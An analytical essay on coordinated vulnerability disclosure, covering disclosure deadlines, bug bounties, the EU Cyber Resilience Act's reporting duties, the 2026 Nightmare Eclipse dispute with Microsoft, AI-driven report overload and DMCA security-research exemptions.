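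Every additional participant could leak the secret, as Levy argued in 2001 about closed groups of vendors and security companies. The agencies' guidance makes the same point about embargoes, periods when everyone agrees to stay silent. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of flaw-finders, normally shares its reports only with the party responsible for the fix. It has seen wider sharing slow patches and raise the risk of leaks, and has found no consistent rule for deciding whom to include.

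Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processor design, so chip makers and operating system makers had to work on them together. Google waited 216 days before publication instead of its usual 90.

### What a deadline changes

A vendor that asks a finder to wait "until we have a fix" is asking for silence with no time limit, and as Schneier complained, most of the risk falls on its customers. A deadline limits the wait to, say, 90 days. A vendor that misses the deadline can expect bad press and an emergency repair, so a manager who wants more programmers to work on the fix can cite the date.

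Setting the same deadline for every vendor also means that the finder doesn't have to judge which excuses for delay are honest. The vendor knows much more than the finder about how long a repair should take, and a vendor that wants to stall can always say it is still testing. The disadvantage of a uniform deadline is that a difficult repair gets no more time than an easy one, so most policies allow some kind of extension.

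Extensions can't be too easy to get, though, because vendors will learn to prepare excuses if a finder accepts every plausible one. Google Project Zero lists only ten extensions in 2,103 cases, and four of those were for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which normally have a seven-day deadline.

If a vendor says that a report is invalid or that it will not issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details as an ordinary bug. The vendor therefore can't dismiss a flaw as harmless and still keep it secret. Project Zero says this has led vendors to assess its reports more carefully.

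### Writing down the unwritten rules

In June 2000 a Chicago hacker and security consultant known as Rain Forest Puppy posted a disclosure policy on Bugtraq. His announcement, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), said that vendors kept complaining that they had never had a chance to respond, or that a finder had broken an "unwritten" standard. He told PC World that the trouble with these rules was that nobody had written them down (Zetter, *Three Minutes with Rain Forest Puppy*, 2001).

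*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), released after more than 400 suggestions, gave the vendor five working days to reply and required an update at least every five working days after that. It set no deadline for the fix. Finders would give a cooperative vendor as much time as it reasonably needed, but could publish if the vendor went silent. For vendors who thought five days too short, the policy stated that finders were not technically obliged to give them any time.

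This rule punished vendors for ignoring a report, but a slow vendor could satisfy it for a year just by sending updates. That October, CERT/CC instead announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). CNET reported the change under the headline *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000). The deadline ended the open-ended waiting that Schneier had criticised, although, according to Government Technology, CERT still declined to publish exploits.

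CERT/CC says it chose a 45-day limit because large organisations already find this hard to meet and a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. It opposes keeping unfixed flaws secret, arguing that finders who see no responsible way to publish often release the details themselves to force the vendor to act. The centre can publish sooner if attackers are using a flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard.

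In *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, Christey and Wysopal (2002) tried to turn such policies into a general standard. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal at the security company @stake. They submitted their draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft required vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days. They had considered five business days but rejected this because holidays and working weeks differ between countries.

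The vendor should then send weekly updates and try to resolve the flaw within 30 days, or explain specifically why it couldn't. The draft asked finders to allow more time if the vendor was acting in good faith. After the patch came out, the vendor could ask the finder to withhold details useful to attackers for up to 30 days. But the draft warned vendors and customers not to assume this would prevent an exploit, since attackers can study the patch. A vendor that knew of others using the same code had to tell them or a coordinator.

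Georgi Guninski, a researcher who published flaws himself, attacked the draft in *Responsibility RFC* as quite similar to Culp's essay on information anarchy. He also noted that Culp had commented on the draft. He had a point, because the draft adopted private reporting and the temporary withholding of details, both of which Microsoft wanted. But unlike Culp's essay, it also allowed finders to announce a flaw, with a coordinator's help, if the vendor failed to resolve it in time. Christey and Wysopal later withdrew the draft from the IETF because that body concentrates on technical matters.

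Two international standards later formalised the procedure. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, first published in 2013, covers how it investigates and repairs flaws internally. A company could now treat vulnerability reports as part of quality control, under standards its auditors would recognise, instead of as a concession to hackers.

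### Google's 90 days

For more than a decade before Google set up Project Zero in 2014, the company's researchers let vendors choose when to publish a flaw. Project Zero says that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. The new team gave every vendor 90 days before it published a flaw.

One of Project Zero's early disclosure deadlines expired two days before the vendor's monthly patch was due. In February 2015, after publishing unfixed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, the team introduced a 14-day extension for vendors that commit to releasing a patch within that time. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that deadlines would also no longer fall on weekends or public holidays. Since 2021, the team has waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that customers have time to install the fix.

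| Policy | Time to acknowledge a report | When details become public |
|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0, 2000 | 5 working days | No fixed date if the vendor stays in touch |
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | None stated | After 45 days, with exceptions |
| Christey and Wysopal, 2002 | 7 days | On an agreed date, with a fix expected in 30 days and some details held back for up to 30 more |
| Project Zero, since 2021 | None stated | After 90 days if there is no fix, or 30 days after a timely fix |

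By July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time. Since the extension became available, vendors had fixed 96.9% of 1,927 flaws in time, 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 during the extension. The other 60 became public without a patch.

Almost all of the increase came from the extra 14 days. Subtracting the later flaws from the total leaves 204 from before February 2015, and vendors fixed 169 of these, or 83%, by the deadline. Afterwards, they fixed 85% within 90 days, though they may have planned around the later date once they knew it was available. The high overall rate still shows that major vendors can usually fix a flaw in about three months when given a deadline.

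Project Zero's results don't show how fast the same vendors would have fixed bugs without a deadline. The closest comparison is the team's experience before 2014, but the software and the vendors' repair teams have changed since then. The team reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates because of the policy. Some of that speed may have come from handling other researchers' reports later, since Google acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

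The formula from the worked comparison gives a rough estimate of how much vendors' record of meeting deadlines benefits their customers, again assuming that an attacker has a 12.7% yearly chance of rediscovering the flaw and that open attacks are ten times as harmful as covert ones. If vendors miss 3.1% of deadlines, the average harm with a deadline is about 4.5 times the daily harm from covert attacks. Silence would cause 93 times that daily harm if the vendor took two years to fix the flaw, but only about six times if it took six months. The deadline is clearly better for customers of very slow vendors. For other customers, the advantage is small and would disappear if open attacks were much more than ten times as harmful as covert ones.

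Project Zero thinks that publishing a few unfixed flaws has little effect on attackers. Modern attacks often need several flaws in sequence, and the team usually publishes only one, with a proof of concept that needs a lot more work. Anyone able to do that work could probably find another flaw. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The team says it sees about as much opportunistic reuse after disclosing unfixed flaws as after its ordinary disclosures.

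That argument is plausible for the difficult flaws Project Zero looks for, but it wouldn't apply to the invoice program, where a single overlong title is enough. It also depends on exploit-writing staying expensive, which Shehada and Qian's results make doubtful.

### Announcing the report first

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of publicly announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement includes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details.

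Willis (2025), who announced the change for the team, said the aim was to shorten the "upstream patch gap", the delay before companies add a supplier's fix to their own products. Linux fixes, for example, are slow to reach Android phones. With early notice, phone companies know to expect a fix and ask about it.

The trial resembles the public timer Ranum had proposed. The main difference is that the finder, rather than a neutral third party, runs the timer, and the finder's company competes with many of the vendors on the list.

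Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws past their deadlines on 3 November 2026, and five were in Google's own products, Android and Pixel phones. The vendor had known about two of the Pixel flaws for 231 days. The 57 reports from 2026 that had closed by then took a median of 42 days to close. The median leaves out the slowest cases, because 50 reports were still open.

The notices might also help attackers decide where to look. Willis answered that they are an alert and not a blueprint, and that everyone already knows complex software has flaws. The heading "Apple, Image Codecs" does cover a lot of code, but when the list shows more than twenty open reports under it, as it did in November, an attacker can reasonably conclude that the code is worth searching. With an AI tool, such a search takes less work than it did when the trial began.

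So far, the public record is least complete for the delay the trial was meant to expose. The page has a column for the first date a user's device is known to have received the fix, but that date was available for only 11 of the 57 closed reports.

### Bug bounties

Under RFPolicy, vendors could expect finders to want credit, or perhaps a free software license. The policy "highly discouraged" payment, or anything that might look like extortion. A finder who knows about an unpublished flaw and asks for money can easily appear to be making a threat, as happened to the students who wrote to FreeHour.

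A bug bounty avoids much of this problem because the vendor makes the offer first. The vendor publishes which kinds of flaws it will pay for and under what conditions, and the finder decides whether to accept. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, but bounties became common only after large companies adopted them. Google began paying for flaws in Chrome in 2010, and Microsoft started a program in 2013. Specialist firms now run bounties for vendors that don't want to handle the reports and payments themselves.

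A vendor that offers a bounty pays for a private report from someone who might otherwise have published the flaw, sold it or never looked for it. The price is often small compared with the cost of an emergency patch. Finders are paid for work that Christey and Wysopal noted in 2002 was seldom compensated. But vendors also regain some bargaining power, since many programs pay only if the finder keeps the report confidential.

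A company that offers bounties also needs people who can fix the flaws that get reported. If it pays for a thousand reports and fixes ten, it has 990 known flaws still open. CISA and its partners mention bounties only near the end of their advice, as something to consider when reviewing a program that already works.

### What vendors gained

When Rain Forest Puppy wrote his policy, vendors could not count on permanent secrecy, because a stranger might post an exploit on Bugtraq without warning. Compared with that risk, 45 or 90 days of guaranteed silence was a good offer. Rain Forest Puppy told Zetter that Microsoft supported his policy, though it was the only vendor that had given him much feedback. When he reported a flaw in a Microsoft product at two in the morning, the company replied within minutes and had a patch ready two days later.

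Suing was an unreliable alternative. Felten still published his paper and Lynn still gave his talk, and both disputes attracted attention that a quiet patch would have avoided. A vendor known for suing also risked receiving no private reports.

A known disclosure date also suited vendors that wanted time to test their patches, as Miller's team at Microsoft did. A vendor with a 90-day limit can fit most repairs into its regular schedule. It can also publish its advisory alongside the finder's account, which tells customers what to do before they hear about the flaw from someone else.

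Vendors also gave up less than it might seem, because most policies let them ask for more time. Publishing an advisory on the day of the patch also makes a company look competent. But acceptance was far from universal. Only 18 of the 53 companies that Gamero-Garrido and colleagues analysed had published a policy on vulnerability reports. The rest may have received too few reports to see the need for one.

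### Governments take up the procedure

In 2020 the US government ordered its civilian federal agencies, through Binding Operational Directive 20-01, to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. The agencies would now receive reports themselves, so they needed an address and a procedure for them, as any software company does.

The joint guidance of 15 July 2026 extends the advice to private companies. CISA wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA), Japan's JPCERT/CC and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain and the Netherlands. It is only advice, but the agencies agree with researchers on several disputed points. They tell vendors to avoid blanket confidentiality agreements and silent fixes, to allow the broadest possible testing, and to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. They also write that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce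 risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently.

The guidance leaves the number of days to the vendor, which may set a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation, and should then work with the finder to adjust it. It also limits researchers, who should exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm that it exists. A vendor may forbid them to copy data, install malware or overload a service.

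The NSA co-authored the guidance, although the Shadow Brokers' leak showed that it had kept serious flaws secret for its own use. The guidance covers how vendors should handle reports they receive, and doesn't commit any government to reporting the flaws it finds. Makers of software built specifically for governments are an exception and should disclose flaws non-publicly.

The European Union has gone further and made some vulnerability reports compulsory under its Cyber Resilience Act. The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The online system for submitting reports was running by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The act will also require makers of digital products to have a coordinated disclosure policy, and full compliance is due in December 2027, according to HackerOne's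 *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

The duty depends on evidence of an attack. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. The consultant's private report in November would therefore not trigger the duty, but the duty would apply if the invoice company learned in December that thieves were sending customers overlong titles.

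The company would then have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, as the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix being available. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable, but the final report is due after a month. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that organisations supporting open-source software must report to the extent that they take part in developing a product.

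The reports go to the authorities, not the public. A company normally reports to the national incident response team in the country where it has its main establishment. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, usually receives the report at the same time, and the national team passes it on to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The Act separately requires the company to inform affected users, but it can do this without explaining how the attack works.

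### A new store of secret flaws

While the Act was still a draft, 56 security experts objected to this part of it in an open letter, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). EFF, which joined them, argued that telling more people about an unpatched flaw makes it more likely to be exploited, and that governments could add reported flaws to their offensive arsenals. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn* described the result as a real-time database of unfixed software, open to dozens of agencies. Such a database would also be an obvious target for spies and criminals.

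The objection uses the researchers' own reasoning about embargoes. If a secret becomes less safe with every person who knows it, a law that sends it to as many as 27 national teams is a poor way to protect customers. The final Act still kept the 24-hour limit.

Defenders of the reporting duty can reply that it covers only flaws attackers are already using, so secrecy has failed before the first report arrives. Authorities that know about an attack can warn hospitals or power companies while the vendor is still working on a patch. The first notifications need only general information and an initial assessment, which may not be enough to build an exploit. In exceptional circumstances, the first national team to receive a report can delay, on security grounds, passing it to the others. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025.

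But a flaw that one attacker knows may still be unknown to almost everyone else, as many of the zero-days Bilge and Dumitras studied seem to have been. A report about such a flaw could be very useful to a second attacker, even if it named only the product and the part under attack.

The power to delay also addresses the fear of leaks better than the fear of government surveillance. It reduces the number of agencies that could leak a report, but the first national team still receives it, and that team belongs to a government. Letting that team decide who else may know does not help someone who fears that its government will use the flaw for surveillance.

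The danger posed by the database will depend largely on how long the flaws in it stay unfixed. The Act requires vendors to report an attack within 24 hours, but its reporting rules set no deadline for the patch. If a vendor fixes a flaw in a week, a thief who steals the database a month later can use that flaw only against customers who haven't updated. A flaw that stays open for 231 days, like the two Pixel flaws on Project Zero's list, would be worth stealing for most of a year.

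## When does coordinated disclosure break down?

Most people who find software flaws are free to ignore coordinated disclosure. A bug bounty binds only those who accept its terms, and anyone else can post a flaw online immediately. In the spring of 2026, one researcher did this repeatedly with flaws in Microsoft products, and Microsoft's response angered many researchers who were not involved in the dispute.

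### Nightmare Eclipse and Microsoft

On 2 April 2026, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published a zero-day, which he named BlueHammer, and an exploit for it. The flaw was in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows. Five more zero-days followed within about six weeks: RedSun, UnDefend, YellowKey, GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma. Most of the six let someone with limited access to a computer gain fuller control of it, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. YellowKey bypassed BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption.

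Attackers soon used three of the six. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Huntress saw attacks using BlueHammer from 10 April, four days before Microsoft released a patch. Attacks using RedSun and UnDefend followed on 16 April, when neither had a patch. In one break-in, Huntress (2026) found all three published tools on the victim's computer. By July, CISA had flagged BlueHammer as a flaw used in ransomware campaigns, according to SOCRadar's *BlueHammer, RedSun, and UnDefend* (2026).

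This is better evidence for the vendors' case than Culp had in 2001. The worms he cited hit people who had neglected to install a patch, whereas these attackers used a researcher's tools against customers who had no patch available. It doesn't show how many customers were harmed, or whether anyone else already knew of the flaws. But Microsoft needed twelve days to fix BlueHammer, and with private notice it could have spent those days on the fix before attackers had the exploit.

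Microsoft's security response centre responded on 27 May in *A shared responsibility*. The centre said that nobody had given it the details before release, and that putting exploit code for unpatched flaws into the hands of criminals was "never justifiable". It also said the company's Digital Crimes Unit would continue to bring cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers took the last phrase to cover anyone who publishes an exploit.

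In the post, Microsoft also promised to welcome reports from anyone, whatever their past dealings with the company. But it had already disabled the researcher's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security analyst, said in comments quoted by Windows Central that it is hard to report flaws responsibly after being banned. According to Notebookcheck, he also recalled that Microsoft had once hired a researcher known as SandboxEscaper after she published zero-day exploits without warning.

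On 1 June Microsoft said it had no intention of taking action against people for doing or publishing security research, but would still work with the police when someone broke the law and caused real harm to its customers. The statement did not make clear which group Nightmare Eclipse belonged to. In CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away*, Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty program, said that it is lawful to publish a flaw or threaten to publish one on a set date, and that the researcher "broke no rule and violated no duty". For her, the "one red line" is using a flaw to extort or attack people.

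A seventh release, RoguePlanet, appeared within hours of Microsoft's June patches, and SignDrop came out on the November patch day, going by the date in Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026). This timing is hard to defend as a warning to users, because an exploit published just after patch day can leave them exposed for a month unless Microsoft issues a special update. In early September the researcher also published exploits for products from Avast, CrowdStrike and Nvidia (Arghire, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*, 2026), whose customers had nothing to do with his complaint against Microsoft.

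A few days later he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of Microsoft's security response centre in Germany. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) summarises his account. In September 2024 managers told Naceri that he would lose his job, and a vice president's email mentioned a concern that he had shared information about a vulnerability with outsiders. Naceri says nobody told him which vulnerability or which outsiders. He turned down a settlement, sued for unfair dismissal in Cologne and lost, at a cost of more than $200,000. Microsoft had not publicly answered this account by mid-September. Naceri also withdrew an earlier claim that Microsoft had sued him, according to WinFuture's *Ex-MS-Angestellter aus Deutschland* (2026).

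His explanation had changed by September. In the spring he complained mainly about Microsoft's handling of his reports, saying the company had refused to communicate, failed to pay or credit him for some flaws, and deleted the account he used to report them. According to *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026), he also said he had reported the flaws to Microsoft before publishing them, which Microsoft denies. Outsiders cannot check either version because the correspondence is private. In September he said the dispute "was never about the bounties" and called the releases a protest against his dismissal.

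Complaints from researchers who had no employment dispute with Microsoft are better evidence of problems with its reporting system. The same week as the June statement, the researcher Ammar Askar announced that his last dealings with the company had gone so badly that he would publish any flaw he found in its code editor, VS Code, without notifying Microsoft first. He then released one, with an exploit. Dozens of other Windows researchers also described bad experiences, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter. People with complaints are more likely to speak up than those whose reports went smoothly, but so many accounts in a few days suggest that Naceri's complaints about slow and opaque handling were at least plausible.

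### Silence as a condition of payment

Naceri could publish because he had no agreement with Microsoft that stopped him, but many finders do have such an agreement. The finder's silence in coordinated disclosure was meant to be temporary, but some bounty programs now make it permanent. Kendra Albert, Park's co-author on the guide to researchers' legal risks, gave a talk about this at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Schneier reprinted the abstract that November in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* and endorsed the argument.

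Suppose the invoice company accepts reports only through a bounty platform. To submit the flaw, the consultant has to accept terms that forbid discussing it without the company's consent. The company decides the flaw is minor and never fixes it. Publishing without consent would break the contract, however long the consultant waits. This is discretionary disclosure, which most bounties require, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*.

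F5's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that when a report stays private, some affected users never hear of the flaw and future customers are unlikely to learn of it. Scanning tools often miss it because it has no public record or CVE number. Secrecy also affects researchers. One reader of Schneier's post observed that those barred from discussing their reports cannot check with each other when a platform rejects one as a duplicate. Another worried that the platforms' collections of unfixed flaws would make work easier for intelligence agencies, a concern critics also raised about the EU's reporting system.

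Bounty terms can also obstruct disclosure when a flaw affects several vendors. *Talking Trojan*, from the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, examined the disclosure of one flaw that affected many products in similar ways. It found a potentially dangerous conflict between the incentives of commercial bounty programs and the needs of coordination among vendors. A bounty pays for a report about one company's product, and that company gains little by letting the finder warn its competitors.

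Vendors have a reasonable case for some confidentiality. A company that pays for a report is buying a service, and the finder can read the terms before accepting. Secrecy protects customers while the company works on a fix, and if the flaw is in a service the company runs itself, customers have nothing to install. *How a teenage hacker became “admin” at Microsoft* (BagheeraAltered, September 2026) describes such a case. A 16-year-old known as Faav reported a serious flaw in one of Microsoft's internal analytics services. Microsoft fixed it in four days and paid him $5,000, but it had editorial control over his account of the flaw and cut parts of it. Other researchers may have lost some useful detail, but users were safe before anyone could have read the account.

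None of this justifies silence about a flaw that the vendor has decided not to fix. The terms could let the duty of confidentiality expire after, say, 90 days. Albert goes further and wants platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure. The talk also covered when contract law makes these restrictions unenforceable, but a finder who lives on bounties may not want to test this, because the platform can close the finder's account without going to court, and that could cut off work from many companies at once.

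### More reports than anyone can check

Many open-source projects have a different problem, because they have no money for bounties and few people to read reports. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, told new members that they could ignore an ordinary bug report but never a vulnerability report. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) explains why he changed his mind. He argues that maintainers owed finders a quick reply and public credit in return for valuable insight into the code and a period of confidentiality. Now anyone, including the maintainers and attackers, can ask a language model to examine the same code. The hard part is working out which suspected flaws are real, and Valsorda finds a security inbox about as noisy as a model's raw output.

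Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for reports and needs two hours to check each one, whether or not the flaw is real. That is enough time for five reports a week. If three arrive, each gets an answer within days. If AI tools raise the number to eight, the backlog grows by three every week and reaches 60 after 20 weeks. A report that arrives then will wait twelve weeks before anyone opens it, which leaves six days of a 90-day deadline. The finder, who has heard nothing in that time, may reasonably conclude that the project doesn't care.

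In October 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, changed their policy to reduce this kind of pressure. Finders should now post flaws of low or medium severity on the public bug tracker and report only more serious ones privately. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urged other projects to do something similar because they are "drowning in vulnerability reports". He did not say how many of those reports come from AI tools.

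The policy of publishing minor flaws without coordination makes sense because coordinating them takes time away from dangerous ones. The worked comparison did not account for the vendor's limited time. But the policy relies on the finder to judge the severity correctly before anyone else has seen the report. A finder who mistakes a serious flaw for a minor one will publish it to everyone at once.

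Some maintainers doubt that secrecy still gives them any extra time. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy posted a fix for a flaw in a web library for the programming language OCaml for review, and minutes later saw probes for that exact flaw on his own server. Madhavapeddy (2026) adds in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit these days* that his AI agents could find the exploit when he told them only roughly what the flaw was about.

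The probes show how dangerous the time between a public fix and its installation has become, although one server's log can't rule out coincidence because automated scanners constantly try common attacks on web servers. The probes do not show that the earlier, private stage is useless. The agent experiment is more relevant to that question because it suggests that even a hint can reveal a flaw. If so, Project Zero's practice of announcing the affected product within a week may be riskier than it seemed in July 2025.

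Short embargoes still help some defenders. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes a serious flaw that his employer, Semgrep, heard about within a day of the planned announcement. The security company's staff used the time to add protections to their product and write notices for customers. Other security companies then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue blamed those companies' marketing departments.

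Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, also defends coordination, arguing that disclosure must remain a human process based on trust, however fast AI finds flaws. Coordination may become even more necessary, because Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more flaws that affect several vendors at once as people with AI tools all examine the same basic code. A maintainer who publishes alone can do the most harm to others when a flaw is shared in this way.

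### Does coordination last only while finders gain from it?

Ten days before Microsoft's post, Casey Ellis argued in "Coordinated, Until It Isn't" that coordinated disclosure works because researchers choose it, that it will soon stop being a rational choice for many of them, and that nobody is prepared for that. *Policy Pulse* applied his argument to Microsoft, saying that researchers' goodwill runs out when vendors leave them to bear the legal risk, the damage to their reputations and the lost time, and then answer their frustration with talk of prosecution. Ellis told Open Source Security (2026) in an interview that he is best known as the founder of Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, so he has a commercial interest in coordination and in persuading vendors to treat finders better.

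On 24 April Jakob Wolffhechel, who works in Copenhagen under the name Moksha, published 89 flaws in Citrix XenServer and the related XCP-ng, systems that let one physical machine run many virtual ones. The disclose.io forum post *Shittrix* (2026), named after the release, lists five of the flaws as critical. Ellis distinguished four decisions Wolffhechel made: to go public, to allow no embargo, to withhold patches from the vendor, and to give the release provocative branding. He argued that vendors who treat these as a single act can use the worst of them to dismiss the rest.

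The same distinctions apply to Naceri's releases. If Microsoft did ignore his reports and close his account, he had a fair argument for going public. That argument is weaker for including working exploits, since he could have described the danger first and released the code later. It gives no reason to publish just after patch day or to expose Avast's customers.

Ellis's general claim is harder to assess, because "gain" can mean almost anything. Simpson reports that in a survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, from about 2016, 92% of the researchers had taken part in some form of coordinated disclosure, and most did not expect money for it. Seventy percent expected regular updates, and those who published instead had often done so after communication broke down. Sixty percent said that possible legal action might put them off working with a vendor. So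 the gain that matters to many finders seems to be a reply and some assurance that nobody will sue them, which would cost vendors much less than larger bounties.

Ellis's claim can't be tested if gain includes the satisfaction of protecting strangers, because then every finder who coordinates must be gaining something. It becomes testable if it predicts that more finders will publish without notice when vendors treat them worse. Askar's decision fits that prediction. Project Zero's record fits it less well, since its staff have coordinated on more than 2,000 flaws without needing vendors to be grateful. But Google pays their salaries and its lawyers support them, so the burdens Ellis describes hardly affect them.

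Ellis's argument about finders also does not fit the curl policy or the broken embargo in November well, because neither involved an ill-treated finder abandoning coordination. The curl developers, who receive reports, decided that handling minor flaws privately was not worth their effort, and the security companies wanted to be first with the news. Coordination seems to need everyone who holds the secret to gain from keeping it, which makes it more fragile than Ellis's argument suggests.

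So far there is little sign that coordinated disclosure has broken down generally. Constantin (2026) reports in *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day hours after Patch Tuesday* that Microsoft's June update, released at the height of the dispute, contained a record 200 or so fixes. Three of them, about 1.5%, were for flaws that someone had already published, according to iThome's *Nightmare-Eclipse*, and two of those flaws were Naceri's. The share is probably higher among flaws found by outsiders, because Microsoft's own staff find some of the flaws it fixes. Some researchers may also have reacted to the threats by keeping a flaw secret or selling it, both of which Moussouris considers lawful. The count would miss those flaws, because neither choice would have led to a patch in June.

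## What do legal exemptions and safe harbors protect, and whom do they leave out?

One reason researchers give for keeping flaws secret is that they fear being sued or prosecuted. Over the past decade or so, lawmakers, prosecutors and companies have tried to reduce that fear, but each of their protections binds only certain people. For example, a company can still sue a researcher whom prosecutors have a policy of not charging, and its own promise not to sue doesn't prevent a prosecution.

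An invented case helps to show the gaps. A student with no professional qualifications hires bicycles through an app. Out of curiosity, the student decrypts the copy on their own phone and reads the code. The app requests each customer's record from the company's server by number, so the student changes the last digit of their own number and sees a stranger's name and recent journeys. The student stops there and emails the company the next morning. Nobody gave the student permission for any of this. After 90 days, the student would like to publish an account of the flaw, along with the script that decrypted the app.

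### The exemption for breaking digital locks

Decrypting the app may violate section 1201 of the DMCA. No one has ever won a case by relying on the permanent exception for security testing, so the student would rely on a temporary exemption. The Librarian of Congress grants these on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

The Librarian of Congress first adopted a broad exemption for security research in 2015. It applied to consumer devices, cars and other land vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using. Researchers had to wait a year before using the exemption, except on voting machines. They also had to work in a "controlled" environment and break no other law. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices and the word "controlled", and it let researchers test other people's systems with the owner's permission. The 2021 version removed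 the condition about other laws, under which a researcher who broke an unrelated statute could also lose the exemption.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) sets the current conditions for the security research exemption. Researchers must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the system's owner or operator. They must work solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, in an environment designed to avoid harming anyone. They must use the results primarily to make that class of device, or its users, safer, and must not handle them in a way that helps people infringe copyright.

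The student's phone meets the first condition. The exemption requires no degree, security job or vendor consent, and it allows publication that mainly serves security. It does not cover the company's server, which the student does not own. It also gives no defence under other laws, including the CFAA, so the company could still sue for breach of the app's license. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office refused a separate exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems in the same 2024 rulemaking.

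The student may break the digital lock but risks a legal claim by giving the script to anyone else. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains in a footnote that the Librarian of Congress can make exceptions to the ban on bypassing locks but not to the ban on supplying tools for it.

The distinction is defensible because a script that decrypts an app for a researcher works equally well for someone who wants to sell pirated copies, and the student cannot control who downloads it. But the distinction also makes findings harder to check, because every researcher who wants to repeat the work has to write a new tool. In an open letter, *Make DMCA About Copyright Again*, 23 organisations including EFF, McAfee and Bugcrowd called this unrealistic, burdensome and risky. They also objected that the permanent exception covers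 a testing tool only if security testing is its "sole purpose", a condition few general-purpose tools could meet. Some of the signatories have a financial interest because they sell such tools. The bicycle student would lose little by leaving the script out, since the flaw is in the server and a few sentences can describe it. But someone who studies the software inside a locked medical pump may have nothing to show other researchers without a tool that opens it.

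### Renewal every three years

The exemption expires because Congress made the ban the default and required recent evidence for each exemption. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is hurting lawful uses of a type of work, or is likely to in the next three years.

Until 2018, people who wanted to renew an exemption had to make the full case again each time. The Copyright Office now uses a shorter procedure for existing exemptions. Someone with personal knowledge signs a declaration that people still need the exemption and that nothing important has changed, and one or two paragraphs of explanation are normally enough. An opponent of renewal must offer evidence, rather than speculation, of a new development such as a court decision or a change in the market.

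The tenth of these proceedings is under way. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents of that exemption met the standard for "meaningful opposition", so its supporters must argue for it again from the beginning. The research exemption should therefore continue from October 2027 to October 2030, although the Librarian has not yet adopted the recommendation.

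People who want new or wider exemptions have until 7 December to submit their evidence. Opponents must answer by 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply by 22 March.

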